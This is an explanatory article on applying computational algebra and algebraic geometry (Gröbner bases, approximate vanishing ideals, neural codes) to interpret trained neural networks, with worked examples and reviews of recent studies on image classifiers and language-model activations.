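# Computational algebra and algebraic geometry as tools for analysing trained neural networks

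## Networks, polynomials and ideals: the background

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets them automatically, and a person who reads them afterwards learns almost nothing about what the network does or how it does it. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain both. Part of the field uses computational algebra and algebraic geometry, which study systems of polynomial equations and the shapes their solutions form. Researchers hope to find an exact system of polynomial equations somewhere in the trained network, then apply existing algorithms and theorems to it.

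In *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning*, Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues (2025) proposed the name "neuroalgebraic geometry" for the study of all the functions that a given network design can compute. The wider subject also includes theorems about idealised networks and experiments on networks with a handful of neurons, but comparatively few results concern networks of practical size. Theorems about idealised networks may or may not hold for practical ones.

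### What a network is, and what there is to study

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer applies an affine map, which multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix W and adds a vector b, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function, to each coordinate separately. With L layers the whole network is

f(x) = σ(W_L · σ( … σ(W₁x + b₁) … ) + b_L),

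though many authors leave out the last σ. The word "weights" covers the entries of both the matrices and the added vectors. A very common activation function is ReLU, which sends z to max(0, z). The values that a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain layers of this kind along with other operations, such as attention, which moves information between positions in a text.

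A tiny network makes the objects of study concrete. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, its activation function is σ(z) = z², and it has no added vectors and no activation function at the output. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, use the same design as an illustration. Suppose training has produced these weights:

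h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)², h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)², output = ¼h₁ − ¼h₂.

Expanding the squares gives x₁x₂, so the network multiplies its two inputs.

An algebraist can study this network's weights, its activations and its input–output function. The weights are the six numbers 1, 1, 1, −1, ¼ and −¼. The activations depend on the input, and for the input (2, 3) the hidden layer produces (25, 1). Over a whole dataset, the activations form a cloud of points that may have a particular shape. For example, if every input lies on the unit circle, every point lies on the line h₁ + h₂ = 2. The input–output function is the polynomial x₁x₂, which does not determine the weights. Doubling both weights that lead into the first hidden neuron and dividing its output weight by four leaves the function unchanged.

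The remaining object is the loss, the network's error on its training data, taken as a function of the weights while the data stay fixed. Write w₁₁, w₁₂, w₂₁, w₂₂ for the weights into the hidden neurons and v₁, v₂ for the weights out of them. For a single training example with input (1, 1) and target 1, the squared error is

(v₁(w₁₁ + w₁₂)² + v₂(w₂₁ + w₂₂)² − 1)²,

a polynomial of degree six in six unknowns. It is zero at the weights above, and also at every rescaled copy of them, so this minimum is not an isolated point at the bottom of a bowl.

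Interpretability researchers want to learn something different from each object. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. From the weights, researchers want to learn which algorithm they implement and which part of the network carries out each step. From the activations, they want to learn what information these carry and in what units. Single neurons are poor units because, as Sharkey and colleagues report, researchers keep finding neurons that respond to several kinds of feature. With an equation that relates many neurons, researchers at least don't have to assume that each neuron has a meaning by itself. From the input–output function, they want to learn what the network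 will do on untested inputs. From the loss, they want to learn why training stopped at these weights when others fit the data equally well.

### Polynomials, ideals and varieties

A polynomial is a finite sum of monomials, such as x²y or y³, each multiplied by a coefficient. The variety of a collection of polynomials is the set of points at which all of them are zero. The variety of xy is the pair of coordinate axes, and the variety of x² + y² − 1 is the unit circle. The variety of both polynomials together is the set of points where the circle meets the axes. We can find these points from a sketch, but with fifty variables we need a procedure that works on the equations alone.

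The procedure relies on the fact that polynomial equations imply other polynomial equations. If f and g are both zero at some point, then so are f + g and hf for any polynomial h. An ideal is a set of polynomials that contains 0 and is closed under addition and under multiplication by any polynomial. The ideal generated by f₁, …, f_r consists of all sums h₁f₁ + … + h_r f_r, where the hᵢ are any polynomials. The polynomials in this ideal have the same common zeros as f₁, …, f_r, so an algebraist can replace the original equations with more convenient ones that generate the same ideal without changing the solutions. By Hilbert's basis theorem, every such ideal has a finite set of generators.

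An ideal contains slightly more information than its variety. The polynomials x and x² are zero at the same single point, but x does not belong to the ideal generated by x², so the ideal preserves the information that the root is double. This matters for networks because a list of minima does not show how flat a function is near each one. Both w² and w⁴ have their minimum at w = 0, but w⁴ is much flatter there.

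Much of algebraic geometry is simplest over the complex numbers, but the weights of ordinary networks are real. Polynomials with real coefficients can have non-real solutions, as x² + 1 does, with both of its roots non-real. A finite count of solutions obtained algebraically is therefore often only an upper bound on the number that a network could realise.

### Gröbner bases, with an example

A natural way to test whether a polynomial belongs to an ideal is to divide it by the ideal's generators and check for a remainder. With one variable this is ordinary long division, but with several variables one must first fix an order on the monomials. The lexicographic order with x ahead of y compares powers of x first and uses powers of y only to break ties, so x² ranks above xy, xy above x, and x above y³. The highest monomial in a polynomial is its leading monomial. Reducing a polynomial p by f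 means finding a monomial in p that is a multiple of f's leading monomial, then subtracting the multiple of f that cancels it. The remainder is what is left after repeating this until no further step is possible.

The trouble is that the remainder can depend on the choices made along the way. Take

f = xy and g = x² + y² − 1,

with leading monomials xy and x², and try to reduce x²y. Subtracting x·f leaves 0. Subtracting y·g instead leaves y − y³, and there the reduction sticks, because neither xy nor x² divides any term of it. Since x²y is x times f, it certainly belongs to the ideal, but anyone who happened to divide by g first would conclude that it does not.

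Set the two attempts against each other and the cause appears:

y(x² + y² − 1) − x(xy) = y³ − y.

This polynomial is a combination of f and g, so it lies in the ideal and must be zero at every solution. Its leading monomial is y³, which division by f and g cannot remove. We therefore add it to the list as a third generator, h = y³ − y. Since h was already in the ideal, adding it changes neither the ideal nor the solutions.

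Bruno Buchberger turned this repair into a general algorithm in his 1965 doctoral thesis and named the result after his supervisor, Wolfgang Gröbner. *Gröbner Bases* (Buchberger, 2001) defines a Gröbner basis as a set of polynomials for which reduction always ends in the same remainder, whatever the order of the steps. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Gröbner basis* gives the equivalent condition that every polynomial in the ideal reduces to 0.

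The procedure takes each pair of polynomials in the current list and multiplies both by just enough to make their leading terms equal. Subtracting one from the other cancels those terms and gives what Buchberger called the S-polynomial of the pair; y³ − y is the S-polynomial of g and f. The procedure then reduces the S-polynomial by the current list. If the remainder is not 0, it joins the list and forms new pairs with the polynomials already there. When every S-polynomial reduces to 0, the list is a Gröbner basis. Buchberger's main theorem is that this finite check is enough, although infinitely many polynomials could in principle reduce in two ways. The procedure must stop because the leading monomial of each new polynomial is not a multiple of any earlier one, and Dickson's lemma rules out an endless list of such monomials. For linear equations the procedure becomes Gaussian elimination,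 and for polynomials in one variable it becomes Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor.

In the example two pairs are still open. For f and h,

y²(xy) − x(y³ − y) = xy,

which is f itself and reduces to 0. For g and h,

y³(x² + y² − 1) − x²(y³ − y) = x²y + y⁵ − y³.

Subtracting x·f removes the first term and leaves y²·h, so this too reduces to 0. The set {xy, x² + y² − 1, y³ − y} is therefore a Gröbner basis.

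We can now solve for one variable at a time. The polynomial h contains only y and factors as y(y − 1)(y + 1), so y is 0, 1 or −1. If y = 0, then f is zero and g = 0 gives x² = 1, so the solutions are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If y = ±1, then f = 0 gives x = 0, which also satisfies g = 0, so the solutions are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The leading monomials xy, x² and y³ also give the number of solutions without solving the system. The monomials not divisible by any of them are 1, x, y and y², and when this list is finite, its length equals the number of complex solutions, counted with multiplicity.

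A polynomial in y alone appeared because the lexicographic order puts x first, which favours eliminating x. Elimination can also be applied to a network with polynomial activation functions. If we write the equations of the small multiplying network with separate variables for its inputs, hidden activations and output, eliminating h₁ and h₂ leaves output = x₁x₂. Larger systems are harder because the computation needed for a Gröbner basis grows, in the worst case, doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Fukasaku, Kabata and Okuno (2025) point this out in *Algebraic Approach to Ridge-Regularized Mean Squared Error Minimization* and restrict their own computations to networks with a few hidden units.

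### How a network becomes algebraic

Most trained networks are not polynomial to begin with, ReLU being the obvious culprit, so researchers need some way to bring algebra in.

The most direct approach is to choose a polynomial activation function. The output is then a polynomial in both the inputs and the weights, and the neuromanifold, the set of all functions that the architecture can compute, can be described by polynomial equations and inequalities. The degree rises quickly. With σ(z) = zʳ and L layers, the output has degree r^(L−1) in the inputs, as Kohn and colleagues note, so a five-layer network with cubic activations has degree 81. Marchetti and colleagues concede that practitioners rarely use such activation functions, but reply that polynomials can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely on a bounded region, and that some working components, such as attention without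 its normalisation step, are already polynomial. This reply is fair for output values but weaker for exact properties, such as which weights compute the same function, because two networks can have very similar outputs and still differ in those properties.

ReLU networks can also be described exactly, but in a different way. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so the input space divides into polyhedra, and the network is a single affine function on each one. Tropical geometry, which replaces addition with the maximum and multiplication with addition, describes how these pieces fit together.

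We can also ignore the sizes of the activations and record only which neurons are on. Each input then gives a string of 0s and 1s, and polynomials over the field with two elements, where x² = x for both values, can describe which strings occur. Curto and colleagues introduced this construction for neural codes in neuroscience, and *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla, 2026) applies it to artificial neural networks that classify.

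Sometimes the task itself is algebraic. A network that learns addition modulo a number, or multiplication in a finite group, has to reproduce a structure that mathematicians know thoroughly, and their knowledge suggests what to look for in the weights. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers recognised only afterwards.

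Finally, algebraic geometry can be applied to the loss, even when neither the loss nor the network is polynomial. If the loss is analytic near a minimum, meaning that a convergent power series represents it there, many of the results about polynomials near a singular point still apply. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, uses these results to assign a minimum a learning coefficient, a number that measures how degenerate the minimum is. This approach is general but gives little detail, since a single number describing the surroundings of the weights falls far short of explaining the algorithm they carry out.

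The work described so far uses algebra to explain networks, while a separate line of research trains networks to do algebra. Fukasaku and colleagues report that Kera and colleagues (2024) used a transformer to approximate Gröbner bases much faster than exact methods can compute them, though less rigorously. Success at such tasks is evidence that a network is good at algebra, but it doesn't show how the weights produce the answers. The transformer that learned modular addition was also trained to do algebra, but researchers were interested in how it worked internally rather than in using it to add.

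## Polynomial equations satisfied by activations

Suppose we show a network a thousand photographs of cats and record one layer's activations for each. This gives a thousand points in a space with one dimension per neuron. If the points lie on a curve or a surface instead of filling the space, some polynomials are zero at all of them. The vanishing ideal of a set of points is the set of all polynomials that are zero at every point. Computing it means finding the equations that given points satisfy, the reverse of solving equations as in the previous section.

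### From points to equations

Wirth and Pokutta (2022), in *Conditional Gradients for the Approximate Vanishing Ideal*, trace the first algorithm for this task to Möller and Buchberger in 1982. The Buchberger–Möller procedure goes through the monomials in a fixed order, lower degrees first. It evaluates each monomial at every data point, giving a column with one entry per point, and tests whether this column is a linear combination of the columns of the monomials it has kept. If so, subtracting the same combination of kept monomials from the new monomial gives a polynomial that is zero at every data point, which the procedure records as a generator of the ideal. If not, it keeps the monomial. It can skip every proper multiple of a generator's leading monomial, because multiplying the generator already gives an equation for that multiple.

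In the previous section, solving xy = 0 and x² + y² = 1 gave the four points (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). The procedure below starts from these points.

| Monomial | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | kept |
| y | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | kept |
| x | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | kept |
| y² | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | kept |
| xy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | generator xy |
| x² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | generator x² + y² − 1 |
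| y³ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | generator y³ − y |

The procedure stops there because every remaining monomial is a multiple of xy, x² or y³. The generators are the Gröbner basis from the previous section. The procedure kept four monomials, the most possible for four points, because at most four columns with four entries can be linearly independent. Wirth and Pokutta use the same argument to show that, for any dataset, the number of monomials kept is at most the number of points.

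Now suppose that the four points are a sample from the unit circle. Then x² + y² − 1 describes the circle, while xy is zero at all four points only because of which points were sampled. The procedure records both polynomials without distinguishing between them. If we add the point (3/5, 4/5), which is also on the circle, xy is no longer zero at every point and the procedure drops it as a generator. But it now records xy² − (4/5)xy, which fits the five points and is just as accidental. Adding more points from the circle raises the degree of these accidental polynomials but never eliminates them.

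Pelleriti, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximating Latent Manifolds in Neural Networks via Vanishing Ideals* that the variety of a finite sample's exact vanishing ideal is the set of sampled points. The ideal therefore gives no information about the activations of new inputs, even those from the same class.

The list of generators also depends on the order of the variables. The table takes y before x, and if we take x before y, the last generator becomes x³ − x rather than y³ − y. Both lists generate the same ideal, but the dependence on order is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret individual equations, because the numbering of neurons in a layer is arbitrary.

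### Allowing for error

When activations scatter slightly around a circle, the exact test would miss the circle. Six such points generally lie on no curve of degree two, so the test would keep x² as independent. More generally, Fassino notes in *Almost Vanishing Polynomials for Sets of Limited Precision Points* (2008) that very small changes in the data can reverse the result of the linear-dependence test and so change the later steps of the procedure.

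The usual remedy is a tolerance, written ψ. A polynomial g vanishes approximately on the points z₁, …, z_m if its mean squared value is small enough:

(g(z₁)² + … + g(z_m)²) / m ≤ ψ.

Any polynomial can meet this condition if its coefficients are scaled down far enough. On the four points above, x − 10 takes the values −9, −11, −10 and −10, with a mean square of 100.5. Multiplying it by 0.01 reduces the mean square to about 0.01, which would satisfy a tolerance of 0.1, although none of the points is near the line x = 10. *Spurious Vanishing Problem in Approximate Vanishing Ideal* (Kera and Hasegawa, 2019) named this problem and proposed normalising the coefficients. *Approximate Vanishing Ideal Computations at Scale* (Wirth, Kera and Pokutta, 2022) notes the opposite error, in which a polynomial that fits the data well can fail the test merely because its coefficients are large.

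Algorithms that work through monomials in order can prevent rescaling by fixing the coefficient of the leading monomial at 1. Vanishing component analysis, which Livni and colleagues introduced in 2013, cannot do this because it builds its generators from other polynomials and uses no monomial order. *Monomial-agnostic computation of vanishing ideals* (2021) gives such methods a normalisation based on the gradients of the polynomials at the data points.

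Even with the leading coefficient fixed, a loose tolerance can accept polynomials that describe no structure in the data. If three coordinates vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, the data have no structure, yet the product of the three has a mean square of 1/27, or about 0.04, and would count as vanishing at ψ = 0.1. Products of numbers with absolute value below 1 are small, so high-degree monomials pass more easily whether or not they describe anything.

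A more basic problem is that the approximate vanishing ideal can become the whole polynomial ring. On the four points, x² + y² − 1 is exactly zero and x² + y² − 0.9 has a mean square of 0.01. Both have leading coefficient 1 and both pass at ψ = 0.1. An ideal that contains both must also contain their difference, −0.1, and therefore 1 and every other polynomial. Pelleriti and colleagues say this typically happens. In fact, the same subtraction works for any finite sample and any ψ above zero, since we can take a polynomial that vanishes exactly and add a small constant.

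The polynomials that vanish exactly on the sample form an ideal that describes only the sample, while those that vanish approximately generate an ideal that doesn't depend on the sample at all. *Simple Approximate Varieties for Sets of Empirical Points* (2010) looks instead for an ideal whose exact zeros are slightly displaced copies of the data points. Researchers working with neural networks have selected polynomials from the finite list that an algorithm returns, without using the ideal they generate.

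Two algorithms produce most of these lists. The approximate Buchberger–Möller algorithm (ABM), due to Limbeck, forms a matrix A from the columns of the kept monomials and the new one. It then finds the coefficient vector of length 1 that gives the polynomial with the smallest values on the data. This vector is the eigenvector of AᵀA with the smallest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is small enough, ABM records the polynomial. Otherwise, it keeps the new monomial.

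Wirth and Pokutta's oracle approximate vanishing ideal algorithm (OAVI) fixes the coefficient of the new monomial at 1 and chooses the others to minimise the polynomial's mean squared value. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and if the minimum exceeds the tolerance ψ, no polynomial with that leading monomial and those other terms can meet it. A second version also caps the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients at τ. When all coordinates lie between −1 and 1, a generator of degree d then changes by at most dτ times the largest change in any coordinate. For x² + y² − 1, d = 2 and τ = 3, so moving a point by 0.01 in each coordinate changes the value by at most 0.06. With this cap, Wirth and Pokutta also prove that, on average, the generators remain small on new points from the same distribution. This guarantee covers only points that belong to the cloud, so a polynomial that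 is small nearly everywhere also satisfies it.

### Equations for an image classifier

Pelleriti and colleagues applied these algorithms to trained networks of practical, if modest, size. They used ResNets, a standard family of convolutional image classifiers, with ResNet-18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ResNet-34 on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. They aimed to replace a network's last layers with polynomials, and called the result a Vanishing Ideal Network, or VI-Net.

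In a toy example, one class lies on the unit circle and another at the origin. No straight line separates them, because the first class surrounds the second. But |x² + y² − 1| is 0 on the first class and 1 on the second, so a threshold on this feature separates them. A VI-Net computes generators for each class and passes their absolute values to a linear classifier as features.

Pelleriti and colleagues made several compromises to run the algorithms on real activations. Earlier methods had handled about 67 dimensions, so they reduced the activations to 128 dimensions by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then used a tanh function to map each coordinate to the range from −1 to 1. They ran the computations on random subsets of each class, reduced the numerical precision, and limited the polynomial degree to 5. They set the tolerance ψ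 to 0.1.

They then discarded many of the polynomials. For a generator p of one class, they averaged |p| over each of the other classes and took the smallest average as its score. A low score means that p also nearly vanishes on another class, so it can't distinguish the two. In the toy example, xy would score 0, since it is zero at the origin as well as at the four sampled points. Most generators captured the structure of the whole dataset rather than anything specific to their class. The loose tolerance may be partly responsible, because a product of several small coordinates easily passes it. Finally, they retrained the surviving coefficients together with the linear classifier, using gradient descent.

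In the table below, the Tiny, Small and Medium versions of each network keep roughly 30, 50 and 80 per cent of the original layers, and the Large version omits only the last layer.

| Network | CIFAR-10 parameters | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 parameters | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI-Net Tiny | 1.86M | 88.62% | 3.52M | 71.94% |
| VI-Net Small | 2.84M | 92.66% | 5.88M | 74.03% |
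| VI-Net Medium | 4.35M | 92.92% | 14.60M | 74.66% |
| VI-Net Large | 9.20M | 93.02% | 19.32M | 74.78% |
| Original ResNet | 11.24M | 92.89% | 20.35M | 74.75% |

On CIFAR-100, the Small network loses 0.72 percentage points of accuracy and has less than a third of the parameters. However, the CIFAR-100 parameter counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which describes a coefficient matrix of 12,800 polynomials by 512 monomials. Stored in full, that matrix has 6.6 million entries, but the results table lists 0.67 million parameters for the polynomials. Counting every entry and the final classifier would bring the Small network to about 13 million parameters, which would reduce the saving but not eliminate it.

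Pelleriti and colleagues compared the VI-Net with two controls. The first put only a linear classifier on the shortened network, and its accuracy fell sharply as they removed more layers. On CIFAR-10, though, it did as well as the VI-Net until about a fifth of the convolutional layers were gone, so the polynomials added nothing up to that point. The second control used a polynomial layer of the same shape with randomly chosen monomials. The VI-Net generally beat it, which is good evidence that the algorithms pick useful monomials, although the two were close at the starts of ResNet-34's residual blocks. Neither control was an ordinary ReLU layer trained in the same position, so the results don't show whether a polynomial layer is a better replacement than a ReLU layer.

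The number of generators rose sharply as more layers were removed. With 6.7 per cent of ResNet-18's layers removed, ABM took 7 seconds and returned 1,280 polynomials built from 130 monomials. With 64.5 per cent removed, it took 6,468 seconds and returned 53,132 polynomials built from 8,386 monomials. For ResNet-34, the count rose from 12,997 polynomials to 188,743 over a similar range. Even the largest calculation used a tiny fraction of the roughly 321 million monomials of degree at most 5 in 128 variables.

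The figure of 1,280 equals ten classes times 128 coordinates. Together with a monomial count barely above 128, this suggests that nearly all the equations at this depth are linear. In that case, each class lies close to a flat subspace, which would help explain why a linear classifier does well there. Closer to the input, the classes have more complicated shapes. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the number of monomials correlated strongly with a standard estimate of the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the points vary locally.

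These counts may be the most interpretable part of the work, since ABM produces them before any retraining. The final polynomials are harder to interpret because gradient descent adjusts their coefficients to classify images, and nothing in that step requires a polynomial for cats to stay near zero on cat images. Pelleriti and colleagues report the accuracy after retraining, but not how well the retrained polynomials still vanish. Unless someone checks this, the polynomials are best regarded as useful features rather than equations that the activations satisfy.

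Retraining changes the polynomials' coefficients but keeps their monomials. ABM and two versions of OAVI gave VI-Nets of similar accuracy, and Pelleriti and colleagues suggest that, with the coefficients retrained, the methods differ mainly in the monomials they select. A monomial such as z₃z₁₇ multiplies two principal components, each a mixture of many activations, and no one has explained what such a product represents. On CIFAR-10, in networks with up to 40 per cent of their layers removed, accuracy dropped noticeably only when pruning eliminated more than 90 per cent of the polynomials. Most of the polynomials therefore weren't needed for classification, but a few hundred polynomials in 128 unlabelled coordinates are still not an explanation a person could use.

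### Circles in language models

Interpretability researchers have found shapes in language models that are easier to interpret, usually by choosing a concept and then looking for its geometry. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, lists loops for days of the week and months of the year, and smooth curves for years in history. Engels and colleagues reported the best-known case, in which the activations for the seven days lie in calendar order around a circle.

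Polynomial equations describe a circle well. In a 64-dimensional space, 62 linear equations specify the plane and one quadratic equation specifies the circle within it. But researchers have generally fitted curves instead. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues did this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), using Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They gave it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", reduced the activations to 64 dimensions and averaged them for each answer. Then they joined the averages with a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces.

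A spline has a practical advantage over an equation because it comes with a coordinate along the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues could therefore replace the model's activations with successive points on the curve and watch the output change. Along the curve, probability passed steadily from one day to the next. When they instead moved in a straight line between two days, probability jumped between non-adjacent days. Pelleriti and colleagues made no comparable intervention, so the evidence that the weekday curve matters to the model's output is stronger than the evidence that the VI-Net equations do.

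It is less clear that the whole curve matters. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) argues that the model represents the weekdays as seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. The researchers moved the activation of a weekday around the ring at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how strongly a small further change would affect layer 28. This sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday, and the model's output changed in steps.

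Time of day did not fill the gaps between days on the ring, even though late on Monday is close to Tuesday. Giving the model clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Moving the activation along the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it out of the plane of the ring shifted the hour by one or two. In tens of thousands of excerpts from ordinary web text, the activations fell into seven clusters with few points between them.

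Gupta and colleagues did find smoother changes when they intervened at layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had worked. They attribute this to late layers representing the output rather than the concept of a weekday. If they are right, the two sets of results are compatible, and a smooth path through the output probabilities is little evidence of how earlier layers store the day. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about splines in particular. In one example with months, the fitted spline curved so strongly that it passed through regions with few activations, and the model's output became unnaturally smeared.

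The seven weekday clusters raise the same problem as the four points. A quadratic equation for the circle would fit the weekday averages well, but so would equations satisfied only at those seven averages. Neither fit shows whether the model uses the points in between. Testing that requires new inputs and interventions.

### What persistent homology records

Persistent homology is another way to study the shape of a point cloud, and it uses no equations. It places a ball around each point, grows all the balls at the same rate, and records when separate pieces join and when holes appear and close. For the four points (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), neighbouring balls first touch at a radius of about 0.71 and form a ring. At radius 1 the balls meet in the middle and close the hole, so the method records one loop, lasting from radius 0.71 to 1.

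Small errors in the data change these radii only slightly, so the method avoids the abrupt failures of the exact linear-dependence test. It also doesn't depend on the order of the coordinates. But it discards most of the geometry. A circle, an ellipse and a crumpled closed curve can all produce one long-lived loop, and the method gives no formula for testing whether a new activation lies on the same shape. It can't settle the argument about weekdays either, because seven tight clusters around a circle produce a loop just as a continuous ring does.

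### Equations for transformer activations

No study of vanishing ideals in the hidden layers of a transformer appears to have been published by October 2026, and Pelleriti and colleagues mention transformers only as a direction for future work. The nearest case concerns the end of the network. Almost all current language models rescale their last activation vector to a standard length, which places it on a sphere (or very nearly, because of a small constant that prevents division by zero). A final linear map then turns this vector into scores for the possible next tokens, which are words and word fragments. Since a linear or affine map turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, the scores satisfy a quadratic equation.

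Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, fitted the equation of an ellipsoid to the outputs of a language model with one million parameters and a hidden size of 64. They recovered the stretch, rotation and offset of the model's last layer from the fitted ellipsoid with high accuracy. They proposed using the ellipsoid as a signature, because a set of output scores lies on the ellipsoid of the model that produced it and almost certainly not on any other model's.

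Because the form of the equation was known in advance, Finlayson and colleagues did not have to separate real structure from accidents of the sample. But a general method for fitting quadratic surfaces sometimes returned a surface that wasn't an ellipsoid, so they had to switch to one that fits only ellipsoids. The equation follows from the architecture, so an untrained model would satisfy one of the same kind, and finding it shows nothing about what the model has learned about language.

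Fitting a quadratic equation in d variables requires determining d(d + 3)/2 coefficients, so Llama 3 8B, whose hidden size is 4,096, would require about 8.4 million outputs. The running time grows as the sixth power of d. Finlayson and colleagues extrapolated from their small experiments that fitting the equation for a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously.

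## On–off patterns of neurons as Boolean ideals

If we record only whether each neuron is on, every value is exactly 0 or 1, so we can check whether a polynomial vanishes on the data without needing a tolerance. However, we no longer know how strongly any neuron responded.

A ReLU neuron is on when the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant b is positive. The codeword of an input has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off, in a fixed order. The neural code is the set of codewords that occur. For example, the neurons max(0, t − 1) and max(0, t − 2), which share a single input t, give the codeword 00 when t ≤ 1, 10 when 1 < t ≤ 2, and 11 when t > 2. The codeword 01 never occurs, because any input that turns on the second neuron also turns on the first.

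The algebra of such codes comes from the study of biological neurons. Place cells, in the brain's hippocampus, fire when an animal is in a particular region of its surroundings. In *The neural ring*, Curto, Itskov and colleagues (2012) asked what we could learn about the surroundings from the firing alone. For example, if two cells never fire together, their regions don't overlap. If cell 2 fires only when cell 1 does, region 2 lies inside region 1. In an artificial network, a neuron's region is the set of inputs that turn it on.

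### From missing codewords to an ideal

The polynomials here have coefficients in the field with two elements, where 1 + 1 = 0. For each string that never occurs, we write the polynomial that equals 1 at that string and 0 at every other. It has a factor xᵢ for each neuron that is on and a factor 1 − xⱼ for each that is off, so the string 010 gives (1 − x₁)x₂(1 − x₃). These polynomials generate the neural ideal, and their common zeros are exactly the codewords, the strings that do occur.

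Garcia, García Puente and colleagues (2016), in *Gröbner Bases of Neural Ideals*, give an example with three neurons and the codewords 000, 100, 001, 101 and 111. The missing strings 010, 110 and 011 produce the generators

x₂(1 − x₁)(1 − x₃), x₁x₂(1 − x₃), x₂x₃(1 − x₁).

Adding the first two gives x₂(1 − x₃), because (1 − x₁) + x₁ = 1. Adding the first and third likewise gives x₂(1 − x₁). These two polynomials generate the whole ideal, and they mean that neuron 2 fires only when neurons 1 and 3 both do.

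All the polynomials in this example are pseudo-monomials, products in which each variable appears at most once, either as xᵢ or as 1 − xᵢ. A pseudo-monomial in the ideal rules out one combination of states:

| Pseudo-monomial | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | neurons 1 and 2 never fire together |
| x₁x₃(1 − x₂) | whenever neurons 1 and 3 fire, so does neuron 2 |
| (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) | at least one of neurons 1 and 2 is always on |

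The canonical form of the ideal is the set of all its pseudo-monomials that are not multiples of smaller ones. In one example from Curto and colleagues, five neurons produce 13 of the 32 possible codewords. The 19 missing strings give 19 generators, but the canonical form has only six. Unlike the generators found by the Buchberger–Möller procedure, the canonical form doesn't depend on an ordering of the variables. But it can still contain redundant statements. If neuron 1 fires only when neuron 2 does, and neuron 2 only when neuron 3 does, the canonical form also includes the statement that neuron 1 fires only when neuron 3 does.

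A relation can hold because of the weights or only because of the data. In the example with the input t, x₂(1 − x₁) = 0 for every possible input. But if every input in the dataset exceeded 1, the ideal would also contain 1 − x₁, meaning that neuron 1 is on for the whole dataset. *A no-go theorem for one-layer feedforward networks* (2013) avoids this confusion by studying the codes a single layer can produce from unrestricted inputs.

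Geometry limits the possible codes. Each first-layer neuron is on in a half-space, which is convex, and Curto and colleagues prove that convex regions cannot produce the three-neuron code containing every string except 111 and 001. Since 101 and 011 occur, region 3 contains a point of region 1 and a point of region 2, and the line segment joining these points stays in region 3. Since 001 never occurs, regions 1 and 2 must together cover the segment, so they overlap somewhere on it. All three neurons are on there, which gives the excluded string 111. Neurons in later layers can have regions that are not convex, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

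### A network that computes XOR

Yerrapati and colleagues work out the ideal for a small network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They count the inputs as neurons x₁ and x₂. A hidden neuron turns on when its weighted sum reaches its threshold, which is 1 for x₃ and 2 for x₄. For the input (1, 0), both sums are 1, so x₃ turns on and x₄ stays off. In general, x₃ is on when at least one input is 1, and x₄ is on only when both are 1.

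| Input | Class | Codeword |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0000 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1010 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0110 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1111 |

For class 1, only two of the sixteen possible strings are allowed. We can find the canonical form with the method of Curto and colleagues, which starts from the allowed codewords. At 1010 the polynomials 1 − x₁, x₂, 1 − x₃ and x₄ are zero, and at 0110 the polynomials x₁, 1 − x₂, 1 − x₃ and x₄ are zero. Multiplying each polynomial in the first list by each in the second gives sixteen products. Two of them, x₁(1 − x₁) and x₂(1 − x₂), are zero for every string and can go. Replacing squares such as x₄² by x₄ and striking out multiples leaves

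x₄, 1 − x₃, x₁x₂, (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂).

Yerrapati and colleagues give a slightly different set of generators for the class-1 ideal:

1 − x₁ − x₂, x₁x₂, 1 − x₃, x₄.

The generator x₄ means that the AND neuron must be off, and 1 − x₃ means that the OR neuron must be on. The generator x₁x₂ means that the inputs are not both 1. Since 1 + 1 = 0, the polynomial 1 − x₁ − x₂ is zero when exactly one input is 1, and equals 1 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). It therefore already rules out the case that x₁x₂ rules out. Multiplying it by x₁ confirms this:

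x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂) = x₁ − x₁² − x₁x₂ = x₁x₂,

because x₁² = x₁ and −1 = 1. So x₁x₂ is redundant, and three generators are enough.

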